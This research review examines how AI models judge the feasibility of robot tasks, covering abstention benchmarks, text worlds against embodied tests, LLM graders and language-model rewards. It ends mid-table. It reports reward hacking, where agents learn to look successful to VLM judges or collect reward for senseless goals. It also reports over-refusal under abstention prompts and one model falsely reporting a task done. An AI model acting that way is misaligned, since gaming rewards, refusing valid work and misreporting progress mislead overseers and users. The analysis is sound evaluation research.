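In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (May 2026), Doguhan Yeke and colleagues tested whether models abstain when they should. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions, and the model should abstain on all of them. Each model received an image, an instruction and a description of a robot that can see, move around and handle objects, and wrote what the robot would do. GPT-5.4 Mini labelled each response as acting or abstaining. Its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200 responses.

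To produce the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image with their colour, size, state and location, and added some ordinary objects that were not there. A program then searched the list for problems, such as two bowls of the same colour or an object too large for a container in view, and put the objects into one of 171 templates. If the list contained two red bowls, for example, the program could write "pick up the red bowl". The researchers kept at most one instruction of each kind per image. Anyone can trace why an instruction is in the benchmark, but any mistakes in Claude's list carry over into the answer key.

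The table gives the share of instructions on which a model abstained. The last column is the average for the six main models.

| Problem | Example | Number | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck" (there is none) | 1,250 | 75.2% | 31.7% | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" (there are several) | 420 | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
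| Underspecified request | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 20.5% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 12.0% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 31.8% | 60.3% | 16.9% | 25.0% |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 26.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 44.8% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 17.9% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the white bowl without touching it" | 837 | 36.3% | 16.6% | 29.0% | 23.7% |
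| False premise | "Turn off the monitor" (it is already off) | 957 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| All | | 6,069 | 39.0% | 16.5% | 12.9% | 20.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, more than twice as often as Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4% of the instructions, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Size made little difference among three versions of GPT-5.4, which all abstained on between 12 and 15%.

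### Few of the instructions test feasibility

Fewer than 1% of the instructions in RoboAbstention are physically infeasible, and all 50 involve putting an object into a container too small for it, which no robot could do, whatever its body. A much larger group requires capabilities the robot lacks, but these are senses, such as smell, hearing and a sense of temperature. A model could therefore score well without knowing that a sponge is too wide for a gripper or that a jar takes two hands to open.

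Infeasible instructions are scarce in other collections too. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) includes only 13 in its 258 examples.

There is a little evidence on instructions that a robot's arm cannot carry out. *HELP* (2025) describes a planner for household robots with a module that estimates whether a task is feasible. The module was right 77% of the time and reliably rejected tasks such as writing Python code. But it approved folding laundry and assembling a jigsaw puzzle for a robot that could only pick things up. Both are ordinary household activities for people, so these mistakes are what one would expect if the module judged plausibility instead of feasibility.

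About half of the RoboAbstention instructions test whether a model can tell which object or place the person means. In some of these cases, abstaining isn't clearly the best response. Somebody who asks for a wooden block to be moved, when several similar ones are on the table, may prefer that the robot move the nearest one rather than ask which. The missing objects are also absent from only one photograph, and the robot can move around to look for them. A response that proposes looking for the rubber duck counts as abstaining, but one that also proposes handing it over can count as acting. *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more natural arrangement, in which the robot gathers visual evidence and then decides whether to proceed, look further or stop.

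Some of the responses counted as contradictions may not be contradictions either. When told not to touch an object, GPT-5.4 often proposed pushing it with something else, such as a cloth. Yeke and colleagues count this as a failure, but it could be a good way to deliver a bowl without touching it, just as leaves are an odd but workable filling for a pillow.

Most of GPT-5.4's errors are harder to defend. In 430 cases it invented an object that the image didn't show, and in 188 it proposed a physical test, such as squeezing something to see whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. The most common error, with 964 cases, was choosing one of several possible targets without asking.

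### More reasoning, fewer refusals

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much. Yeke and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 Mini at four reasoning settings and found that it abstained less at the higher ones. They suggest that extra reasoning helps a model construct a plausible workaround instead of recognizing that it should stop.

| Reasoning effort | Missing object | Underspecified request | Missing capability | Physical infeasibility | All instructions |
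|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Low | 9.4% | 8.2% | 40.9% | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| Medium | 7.0% | 5.9% | 30.1% | 4.0% | 11.6% |
| High | 4.6% | 5.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

The model abstained 864 times with no reasoning and 597 times at high effort, but this decline is weak evidence about feasibility because missing objects and underspecified requests account for 260 of the 267 lost abstentions. On missing capabilities, a little reasoning helped a lot, and further reasoning undid the gain. That later fall is consistent with the model finding workarounds, but the researchers didn't compare its errors across the four settings, so this explanation is a guess. On physically infeasible instructions, abstentions rose from zero to four out of 50, too few to mean much.

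RoboAbstention has no feasible instructions, so it can't show whether a model that abstains less is also making fewer unnecessary refusals. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a control, pairing 1,636 unanswerable questions about indoor scenes with 1,636 answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions would take physical action to answer. For example, a model that can only look is asked what is inside a closed box. People abstained on 91.2% of the unanswerable questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8%.

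Reasoning reduced abstention here as well, at least in larger models. Qwen3-VL 32B abstained on 31.3% of the unanswerable questions without reasoning and 21.7% with it. The share of its abstentions that were correct rose from 87.5% to 91.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.9% because the extra wrong answers outnumbered the unnecessary abstentions it avoided.

### What a prompt can change

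RoboAbstention's standard prompt asks the model to describe how the robot would complete the task and does not mention declining. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues tried adding a policy on when to abstain, a set of worked examples, or both.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
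| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models' weights stayed the same, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the low scores under the standard prompt. The models could probably already recognize many of these problems but didn't act on them until asked. Similarly, the internal states of base language models can separate possible from impossible events even when their output probabilities don't.

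But the new prompts also contained many hints. The policy lists all eight kinds of problem and mentions smell, hearing and temperature by name. One of the examples is a request to put a chair inside a mug, which is almost the same as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The labels also record only whether a model abstained, not whether it gave the right reason.

The larger problem is that a program could score 100% by refusing every instruction. Both new prompts contained an instruction to act when a task was clear and feasible, and the examples included one such task, picking up a blue sponge. But the researchers didn't count how often the models refused feasible instructions, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from recognizing instructions that can't be carried out and how much came from general caution.

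Wu and colleagues measured this for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. A prompt encouraging abstention raised its recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained, from 28.6% to 75.9%. Its precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Since the two kinds of question are equally common, these figures also give the share f of answerable questions that the model wrongly refused. If r is the recall and P is the precision, then

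P = r / (r + f), so f = r × (1 − P) / P

With the new prompt, f, the share of answerable questions the model refused, rose from 0.286 × 0.231 / 0.769 ≈ 0.09 to 0.759 × 0.432 / 0.568 ≈ 0.58. The model's accuracy stayed near 60%.

A system that explores a building before answering is an even clearer case. With a detailed prompt about abstention, it abstained on 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also refused every answerable one. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 is a different model with a different task, and may well be more discriminating, but its 93.6% doesn't rule out the same behaviour.

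When Wu and colleagues trained the 7B model on examples of when to abstain, its accuracy rose to 86.5%. Replacing the images with random ones hardly changed the result, and a version trained on text alone did equally well. The model had learned which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions rather than how to check the scene. RoboAbstention's templates could allow the same shortcut, since a model can detect the problem from words like "favorite" and "smell" without using the picture.

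One remedy is to score feasible and infeasible tasks in pairs and give credit only when a model gets both right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentAbstain* for software agents that use tools to book flights or manage files. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Tasks with a missing tool were the easiest, at 67% on average. But a software agent can read the list of its tools, while a robot has no list of everything its gripper can do.

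### Failing without refusing

Prompts can do more harm when the model moves the robot directly. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks. They changed valid instructions to make the task impossible, for example by asking for an action the object doesn't allow. On the physically infeasible versions, the models still completed the original, valid task between 16.5% and 68.0% of the time.

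When a model didn't complete the original task, it had usually still tried to. Across all kinds of conflict, the researchers looked at cases in which a model succeeded with the valid instruction but failed with the changed one. In the failed attempts, the gripper still moved, on average, 59 to 74% as far towards its original target as it had in the successful ones. Counting these failures as abstentions would make the models look much more careful than they are.

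Prompting the models to check the instruction before acting did not reliably stop them from completing the original task after the instruction had changed. In both models, the prompt reduced success on valid tasks more than it reduced this error. The drops were 20.2 and 5.4 percentage points for OpenVLA, and 38.8 and 20.8 points for π0-FAST.

### When nothing in the instruction is wrong

A reasonable instruction can fail because of the state of an object. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark for such cases. An agent in a simulated home might have to put a mug in a microwave that is already in use. In other tasks, a pan has been used or a cloth is dirty. The instruction doesn't mention the problem. The agent should wait for the microwave or wash the pan and then continue, so a prompt that makes a model decline whenever something is wrong would not help.

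About half of the tasks have no such problem and serve as a control. The table shows success rates in rooms that were not used to train the planners. ADAPT is also the name of a module that the researchers added to two existing planners.

| Planner | Object available | Object unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| FILM (2021) | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| FILM with ADAPT | 21.5% | 10.8% |
| CAPEAM (2023) | 37.1% | 1.4% |
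| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.2% | 3.7% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT, using GPT-4o | 37.3% | 1.4% |

CAPEAM almost always failed when the object was unavailable, even though the researchers had given it the correct subgoals for the instruction. Its success rate fell similarly in familiar rooms, from 37.9% to 2.2%. These planners are several years old, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

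Before the planner acts on certain objects, ADAPT shows a vision-language model the current view beside two reference pictures of the object, one where it is available and one where it is unavailable. If the model judges the object unavailable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning, and the planner then returns to its original action. In one task, CAPEAM without ADAPT tried to open an occupied microwave, then turned back and forth until it failed after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited and finished the task in 206 steps.

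The module helped FILM much more than CAPEAM, and neither became reliable. One reason is that the module's small vision-language model, though trained for this purpose, was right about availability only about 75% of the time. GPT-4o and the other commercial models were more than ten percentage points less accurate on average. On the control tasks, where the instructions could be carried out, the module interfered little with CAPEAM, but FILM's success rate in familiar rooms fell from 13.6% to 10.7%.

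Some of these obstacles are not physical. An occupied microwave blocks the action, but a robot can put a dirty cloth in a drawer and fails only because the task has an unstated requirement that the cloth be clean. In the new rooms, 316 of the 493 tasks with an unavailable object involve only tableware and 157 involve only an appliance, so the scores depend heavily on whether a planner can infer that people want clean tableware.

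Chen and colleagues also tried a simple program that could read each object's true state from the simulator. It succeeded 46% of the time, against 28% for CAPEAM with ADAPT and 6% for CAPEAM alone. The rates in this comparison don't match the main results, so the ranking is more informative than the exact values. Much of the difficulty seems to be in recognizing an object's state, but the program failed more than half the time even with access to the true states.

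## Why do tests in text worlds overrate these judges?

A text world is a simulated environment that presents its contents in sentences and accepts typed commands, so a language model can act in it without a camera or a body. Every model therefore receives a correct account of the objects around it, which is the same advantage the simple program had in DynAfford.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used text-world test that turns the simulated homes of ALFRED, an image-based test, into text games. A game opens by listing the furniture in the room. When the agent goes to a table, it reads something like "On table 1, you see a mug 1". It then types a command, and the game either confirms that the action worked or prints "Nothing happens". Researchers may also list the permitted commands for the model. The prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents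 in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten, including one for heating an object with an appliance.

The model therefore starts with correct perception, a name for every relevant object and a menu of actions, and no action ever half works.

### Putting a mug in a microwave

To put a mug in a microwave, a robot must make at least seven judgments that a text world either handles automatically or leaves out.

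| Judgment | Text world | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the mug? | The text names the mug and its location | The camera may show only part of it, behind a kettle |
| Can the robot pick it up? | "Take" is on the menu | It depends on the mug's width and weight and on what the gripper is holding |
| How should it carry the mug? | The mug travels with the agent | A full mug has to stay level |
| Can it open the door? | "Open" is on the menu | The robot needs a free hand, a grip on the handle and room for the door to swing |
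| Will the mug fit? | The game may ignore size | The robot has to compare the mug with the opening |
| How should it let go? | The mug is inside once the command succeeds | The mug can catch on the turntable and tip over |
| Did it work? | The reply says so | The robot has to look again |

Shridhar and colleagues note that their own text version can let an agent put a large pot in a microwave that is too small for it.

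With all this settled, the model mainly has to know that people heat drinks in microwaves, which is a judgment of textual plausibility. Errors in the physical judgments also compound. If a robot gets each of the seven judgments right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the step with probability 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70, and heating a drink takes several such steps.

### Plans that read well but don't run

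In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) measured how often sensible-sounding plans run in VirtualHome, a simulated home that accepts simple written commands. They asked language models to plan 88 household tasks. Ten people then judged whether each plan was correct, meaning that it would complete the task. A plan counted as executable if the simulator could understand every step and run it without breaking its rules. For example, a fridge must be open before the agent can take out the milk. A plan can easily be executable without being correct, or correct without being executable. A program that makes the agent wander around the house, for instance, is highly executable but seldom completes the task.

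| Source of the plan | Executable | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-3 175B, in its own words | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 73% | 66% |
| Codex 12B, in its own words | 18% | 65% |
| Codex 12B, translated | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, in its own words | 39% | 29% |

People judged GPT-3's plans to be at least as good as plans written by people, but the simulator could run only one in thirteen of them. GPT-2's plans ran more often because the model tended to copy the example in its prompt, which was a working plan for a different task.

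To make the plans run, Huang and colleagues translated each step into one of the 47,522 commands that VirtualHome allows. If â is the model's own phrase and a is an allowed command, the system picks the command with the highest value of

score(a) = similarity(â, a) + β × P(â)

where similarity compares the embeddings of the two phrases, P is the average log-probability that the planning model gives its phrase, and β is a weight. The chosen command goes into the prompt before the model writes its next step. The full method also gives the model an example plan for a similar task.

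The 8% figure underrates GPT-3, since many plans failed because of their wording. "Microwave the chocolate milk" is clear to a person, but VirtualHome doesn't recognize the verb or the drink. The 73% figure overrates GPT-3, because Huang and colleagues assume that some other system can carry out a command such as "grab cup". A plan can therefore count as executable without anyone checking whether a hand could hold the cup. Correctness also fell after translation, partly because VirtualHome has no commands for some necessary actions. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the standard errors are five to eight points.

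The planner also had no information about what was in the room. In *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022) supplied a list of the objects present and their locations. Their system matched each object in a plan to one on the list and gave priority to objects close to the agent's last position. With GPT-2 as the planner, executability rose from 16.4% to 50.8% on 100 tasks. These percentages measure the share of steps that ran before a plan failed, so they aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues.

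They also scored how closely the final state of the home matched its state after a plan written by a person. This score rose from 33.3% to 49.0%. But the smallest GPT-2, whose plans averaged about one step and rarely ran, scored 33.4%. A plan that changes almost nothing therefore seems to score roughly a third, which makes the original planner look worse and the improvement more meaningful.

The largest gain in executability came from using the names of objects in the scene. This is good evidence that missing scene information causes many bad plans. But the simulator supplied an error-free list of those objects, whereas a robot would have to compile one from camera images.

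### The same tasks in text and images

Each text game in ALFWorld has an image-based twin, so researchers can measure how much an agent's success depends on correct perception. Shridhar and colleagues trained a small agent called BUTLER on the text games, then tested it on the images without further training. An object detector turned each image into a sentence, and a separate program steered the agent around the room. In a third condition, they gave the agent perfect object detection and moved it instantly to any location it chose. The table shows success rates in unfamiliar rooms.

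| Task | Text | Images, perfect vision and navigation | Images, ordinary vision and navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an object and put it somewhere | 83% | 60% | 16% |
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 91% | 27% | 19% |
| All six types of task | 35% | 26% | 10% |

Imperfect vision and navigation caused most of the loss on heating tasks, including the one with the mug and the microwave, but most of the loss on cooling tasks remained even when both were perfect. Shridhar and colleagues attribute this remaining loss partly to physical constraints that the text leaves out, such as size.

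The comparison is somewhat biased toward the text version, because the researchers trained each agent eight times and kept the one with the best text score. But the image version is still easier than a real kitchen, because the agent only has to mark an object in the image and the simulator picks it up.

Text worlds can still be useful for training, despite these scores. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent only on text and another only on images, then tested both in unfamiliar image-based rooms with perfect vision and navigation. The text-trained agent succeeded 34.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the image-trained agent, and its training ran about seven times faster. An agent can learn useful household routines from text even if its text score is a poor predictor of how well it will perform with a camera.

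### Steering an agent through an arena

BUTLER was much weaker than a modern language model. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three leading models of that year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in Animal-AI, a three-dimensional arena with tasks taken from laboratory experiments on animals. The agent, a ball, must collect green and yellow balls, which may be up a ramp, behind a transparent wall or out of sight. The model received an image and wrote short scripts to set how far the agent moved or turned. The prompt explained the kinds of objects in the arena, but no text identified which ones were in front of the agent.

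The models completed some of the simplest tasks and almost none of the harder ones. Children aged 6 to 10 did better at every level of difficulty. The models also never beat the ten best entries from a 2019 competition, although those entries had the advantage of being trained for this arena. Showing the models a solved example made no clear difference.

However, the children could adjust their movements continuously, while a model saw nothing until its script had finished. If it turned the agent halfway round, it could miss a ball that had been directly to the agent's right. The models often lined up almost correctly and went just past the target. They also had at most 30 scripts per task. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that these coarse controls may have hidden some of what the models understood, so the result is a better measure of how the whole system acts than of the model's knowledge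 of physics.

### Images that a planner can ignore

A test can use realistic images and still work much like a text world. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models tasks at two levels of action. In high-level tasks, the model chose from a list of named skills, such as "find an apple". In low-level tasks, it moved a robot a short distance at a time or controlled an arm with seven numbers for its position, orientation and gripper.

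Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the high-level tasks, with 64.0% and 68.0% in the two environments. GPT-4o did best on the low-level ones, with 57.7% on navigation and 28.9% on manipulation. The researchers then tested GPT-4o without images.

| Tasks | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, based on ALFRED | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| High-level, rearranging objects | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% |
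| Manipulation | 28.9% | 16.2% |

GPT-4o did about as well on the high-level tasks without images as with them. In the ALFRED-based environment, the simulator returned text stating whether an action was valid and often why it had failed. Removing this feedback but keeping the images lowered GPT-4o's score on the basic tasks by about ten points. The model could largely work out what to do by trying skills and reading the feedback, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't receive.

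Even the manipulation score reflects some help from the system, which drew numbered boxes around the objects and estimated their positions. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success on the basic manipulation tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%.

### Results from 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at planning. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten models on 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks from existing tests. Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks and 41.8% of the manipulation tasks, Gemini 4 Argon completed 70.1% and 44.0%, and Fable completed 63.7% and 24.7%. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same on both, with 48.4% and 47.8%. The two sets contain different tasks, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure how much worse it does when it has to control a body.

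Only eight planning tasks were completed by all ten models. Seven of them came from VirtualHome, where the agent works with named objects and symbolic commands and can sit on a sofa with a single command. No model completed any of the eight tasks that required steering HumanCLAW's simulated human body onto a seat. In one episode, Gemini 4 Argon told the body to sit, reported that it was seated and stopped, but the simulator's check showed that the task wasn't complete.

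The manipulation tasks also produced outcomes that none of a text world's replies describe. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to put a ball in a bin. It brought the gripper within 2.8 millimetres of the point it had chosen above the ball, but four later checks found that the gripper was empty, and the ball had moved.

Here too, code that ran was often still incorrect. In one set of tasks, each model wrote code to make a robot arm achieve five goals in a row. The code produced an error in 65 of 100 episodes. In 62 of those 65, the model later wrote code that ran, but the arm achieved all five goals in only three of the 62.

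Other tests also show that current models have difficulty operating robots. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), seven models operated a robot at a laboratory bench, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 41.4% of the time. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested models on LIBERO-10, a set of robot-arm tasks. More reasoning effort generally helped GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but Claude Opus 5 got worse at the highest effort setting, and GPT-6 Luna completed no task at any setting.

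The gap between answering and acting may be narrower for the strongest models. In *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 55.9% of questions about embodied tasks correctly but completed only 5.0% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 answered 73.6% of the questions correctly and completed 83.2% of the tasks. The question scores alone would greatly understate the difference in how well the two models completed tasks.

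### Graders who fill in the gaps

A simulator can check whether a ball is in a bin, but when a test ends with a written plan, someone has to judge whether it would work, and a generous reader raises the score. In VirtualHome, for example, GPT-2's entire plan for going to sleep was "Go to bed". Huang, Abbeel and colleagues found that people sometimes marked such plans as correct, perhaps because they filled in the missing steps themselves.

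Language models now do much of this grading. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about videos of everyday and factory work, such as what has to be true before an action can start or how to recover from a mistake. Half are multiple choice. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the open answers against a list of requirements, and three experts scored 900 of the same answers to check its grading. The model's scores correlated strongly with the experts' average (0.835) but averaged 3.04 points higher on a 100-point scale.

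The choice of grader could matter more than that. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's open answers 38.0 points, Qwen3.5-9B gave them 44.2 and Seed2.1 Pro gave them 36.4. The three graders ranked the five models they scored in nearly the same order. A lenient grader is therefore less of a problem for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

An excess of three points is small compared with the differences between text and images in ALFWorld, but its source is more worrying than its size. Lu and colleagues found that the grader misjudged whether a proposed repair was complete, whether the plan checked that a recovery had worked, and which steps depended on others. These details determine whether a fluent plan would work with real objects.

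The questions do at least require the videos. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 37.0 to 20.1 without visual information, unlike GPT-4o's scores on the high-level tasks in EmbodiedBench. But Lu and colleagues didn't run any of the answers on a robot, so even the experts were judging what would probably happen.

### The case for leaving out the robot

Testing a planner without a robot can also be a deliberate choice. If a robot fails to heat a drink, the plan may have been wrong, or the plan may have been fine and the mug slipped. Assuming that a wrong plan never succeeds,

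P(task completed) = P(plan is right) × P(robot carries it out | plan is right)

A robot experiment that records only final success measures the combined effect of planning and execution. In SayCan's mock kitchen, for example, 84% of the plans were correct, but the final success rate was 74%. An engineer who wants to choose a better planner needs to know how often the plans themselves are correct.

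*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its 699 questions show images of a scene and ask the model to work out, for instance, a route, an order of actions that respects several constraints, or how to rearrange objects. Of the 28 models tested, Qwen3.8-Max did best, with 75.0% overall and 81.7% on multi-step planning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.8% and 73.0%. The models don't have to move anything, so a gripper failure can't cause a wrong answer. A model with a high average can still do badly on one kind of problem. Kimi K3 came second overall but solved only 10% of the rearrangement problems.

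Grading is also less of a problem in Plan-Bench, because matching a response to a known answer is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar plan would work. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is given the known answer and, where several answers are valid, a note on the alternatives. It agreed with people on all 200 responses they checked. If those were a random sample, the true disagreement rate is probably below about 1.5%.

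The separation works less well when the right plan depends on the robot. A person can open the microwave door while holding the mug, but a one-armed robot should open it before picking up the mug. Plan-Bench gives the model limits, such as how much a container can hold, and tests whether the plan stays within them. This is a fair test of planning, but a robot's planner would also have to recognize, without being told, that the mug's height matters, and then find out whether the mug fits.

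## What does an agent learn when plausibility is its reward?

Engineers also use language models to reward agents during training. If the model rewards the wrong behaviour, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it, whereas a planner that picks an infeasible step causes one failed attempt. The harm depends largely on what the agent has to do to collect the reward.

### Rewards for reaching a suggested goal

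An agent that gets a reward only for finishing a long task may never finish it by chance, so it has nothing to learn from. Some researchers reward such agents for doing anything new, but a lot of novelty is useless. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had a language model suggest goals instead. They tested their method, ELLM, in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where it works like this:

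1. A program describes in words what the agent can see and what it is carrying.
2. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021, reads this description and a list of verbs, and suggests goals such as "chop tree".
3. The agent acts, and a second program puts its action into words.
4. A smaller language model turns that description and each suggested goal into embeddings, and a program computes their cosine similarity.
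5. If the best match is close enough, the agent receives the similarity as its reward. Each goal pays only once per episode.

Write c for the description of what the agent did, g₁ to gₖ for the suggested goals and T for the threshold. The reward is then

r = maxᵢ similarity(c, gᵢ) if this exceeds T, and 0 otherwise

The formula does not measure whether a goal is feasible. Du and colleagues gave the agent 260 possible actions, many of them nonsense, such as eating a zombie. They then sorted the goals that Codex suggested and those that earned a reward.

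| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | Chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Out of context | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Senseless | Attack a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Impossible goals did no direct damage because the agent never reached them. No action in Crafter places lava, for example, so no description of the agent's behaviour matches the goal of placing it. Most out-of-context goals earned nothing for the same reason. The exceptions arose because the program gave credit for trying an action in front of the right object, so the agent could earn a reward for trying to mine stone without the pickaxe it needed.

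The game offered no such protection against senseless goals, whose share of the rewards was twice their share of the suggestions. When Du and colleagues tried a prompt with fewer examples, impossible goals rose to 24.5% of suggestions and still earned nothing, while senseless goals rose to 54.8% of rewards. The game screened out goals the agent couldn't achieve, as the robot's chances of success did in SayCan, and the model's suggestions determined which of the remaining goals were rewarded.

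With this protection, the ELLM agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty and about nine for an agent with exact rewards for sensible goals. A missing suggestion did more harm than an impossible one. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so the agent got no reward for learning to make one.

All this relied on an accurate account of what the agent had done. Du and colleagues also tried a trained captioner, which described the agent's actions using images and some information from the game. Its mistakes often led to rewards for achievements the agent hadn't unlocked, especially when two goals shared a word. For example, chopping a tree could also earn the reward for chopping grass. The agent did somewhat worse with the captioner but still explored well. However, the captioner described only actions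 that the game had already marked as successful, so this test kept most of the protection against rewarding failed actions.

### Rewards for looking right

In a kitchen, no program reports that the robot has unscrewed a lid. An engineer can instead compare a camera image with a sentence describing the goal. Write l for the sentence and x(s) for the image of state s. With CLIP, a 2021 model that has one encoder for text and another for images, the reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

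R(s) = similarity(E_text(l), E_image(x(s)))

ELLM also uses cosine similarity, but it compares the goal with a description of something that happened. When the reward instead depends on how much the scene looks like the goal, the agent can earn reward even if the goal is impossible. If a jar's lid can't come off, some positions of the arm will still look more like "the jar is open" than others, and training will favour them.

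In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues used this reward to train a simulated humanoid robot, describing each task in one sentence. A person watched 100 recordings of each task. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of recordings, but never crossed its arms or stood on one leg.

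Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The simulated robot may have been unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. The formula still gives a score to every image of its attempts, and an engineer couldn't tell from those scores if the goal were impossible.

The five successes are impressive for such a simple reward, but all eight tasks are poses, and a robot that looks as if it is kneeling almost certainly is. Appearance is less reliable for other kinds of task, since a jar that looks closed may have a loose lid. Visual details unrelated to the task also affected the results. With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, the success rate for kneeling was 36% instead of 100%. Three smaller CLIP models never produced a kneeling robot, so better image models help.

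Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, scored a video of the whole attempt instead of single images. Their model had learned from videos of people doing everyday activities, with no robots. If z_d is the embedding of the task description and z_v the embedding of the video, the agent receives nothing until the last step T, and then

r(T) = z_d · z_v

The description can be a sentence, such as "robot closing green drawer", or a video of someone doing the task. This reward taught a simulated robot to close a drawer and press a button. On harder tasks, such as opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the object without finishing, which is consistent with a reward for resemblance. One demonstration with recorded movements then improved the results by about 200%. Sontakke and colleagues also used the true task reward to choose which version of the trained agent to keep. They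 acknowledge that this reward would not be available on a real robot, so a person would have to watch the robot's progress instead.

Engineers can now ask a vision-language model directly whether a robot has succeeded, but the robot can still earn reward without succeeding. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that in a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, the judge's rewards rose during training even though the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that training with GPT-5 and Gemini as judges also failed mainly because the robot learned to look successful.

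### False positives and false negatives

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides a judge's mistakes into false positives, which reward behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and false negatives, which give almost no reward to behaviour that does.

Cosine similarity is prone to false positives. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words and can have similar embeddings, although they lead to different results. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, picking up the tool alone may score well. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking recordings that matched their instructions, then negating the instruction, playing the recording backwards, cutting off part of it or putting the steps in the wrong order. The scores often stayed high even though the recordings and instructions no longer matched.

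They then trained agents in Crafter, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and a navigation task called Minigrid. One of their rewards was a variant of ELLM that replaced the suggested goals with expert instructions and used a learned comparison of images and text to judge whether the agent had followed them. The table also includes BiMI, a remedy Huang and colleagues propose, and a method that rewards only novelty. Higher scores are better.

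| Extra reward during training | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
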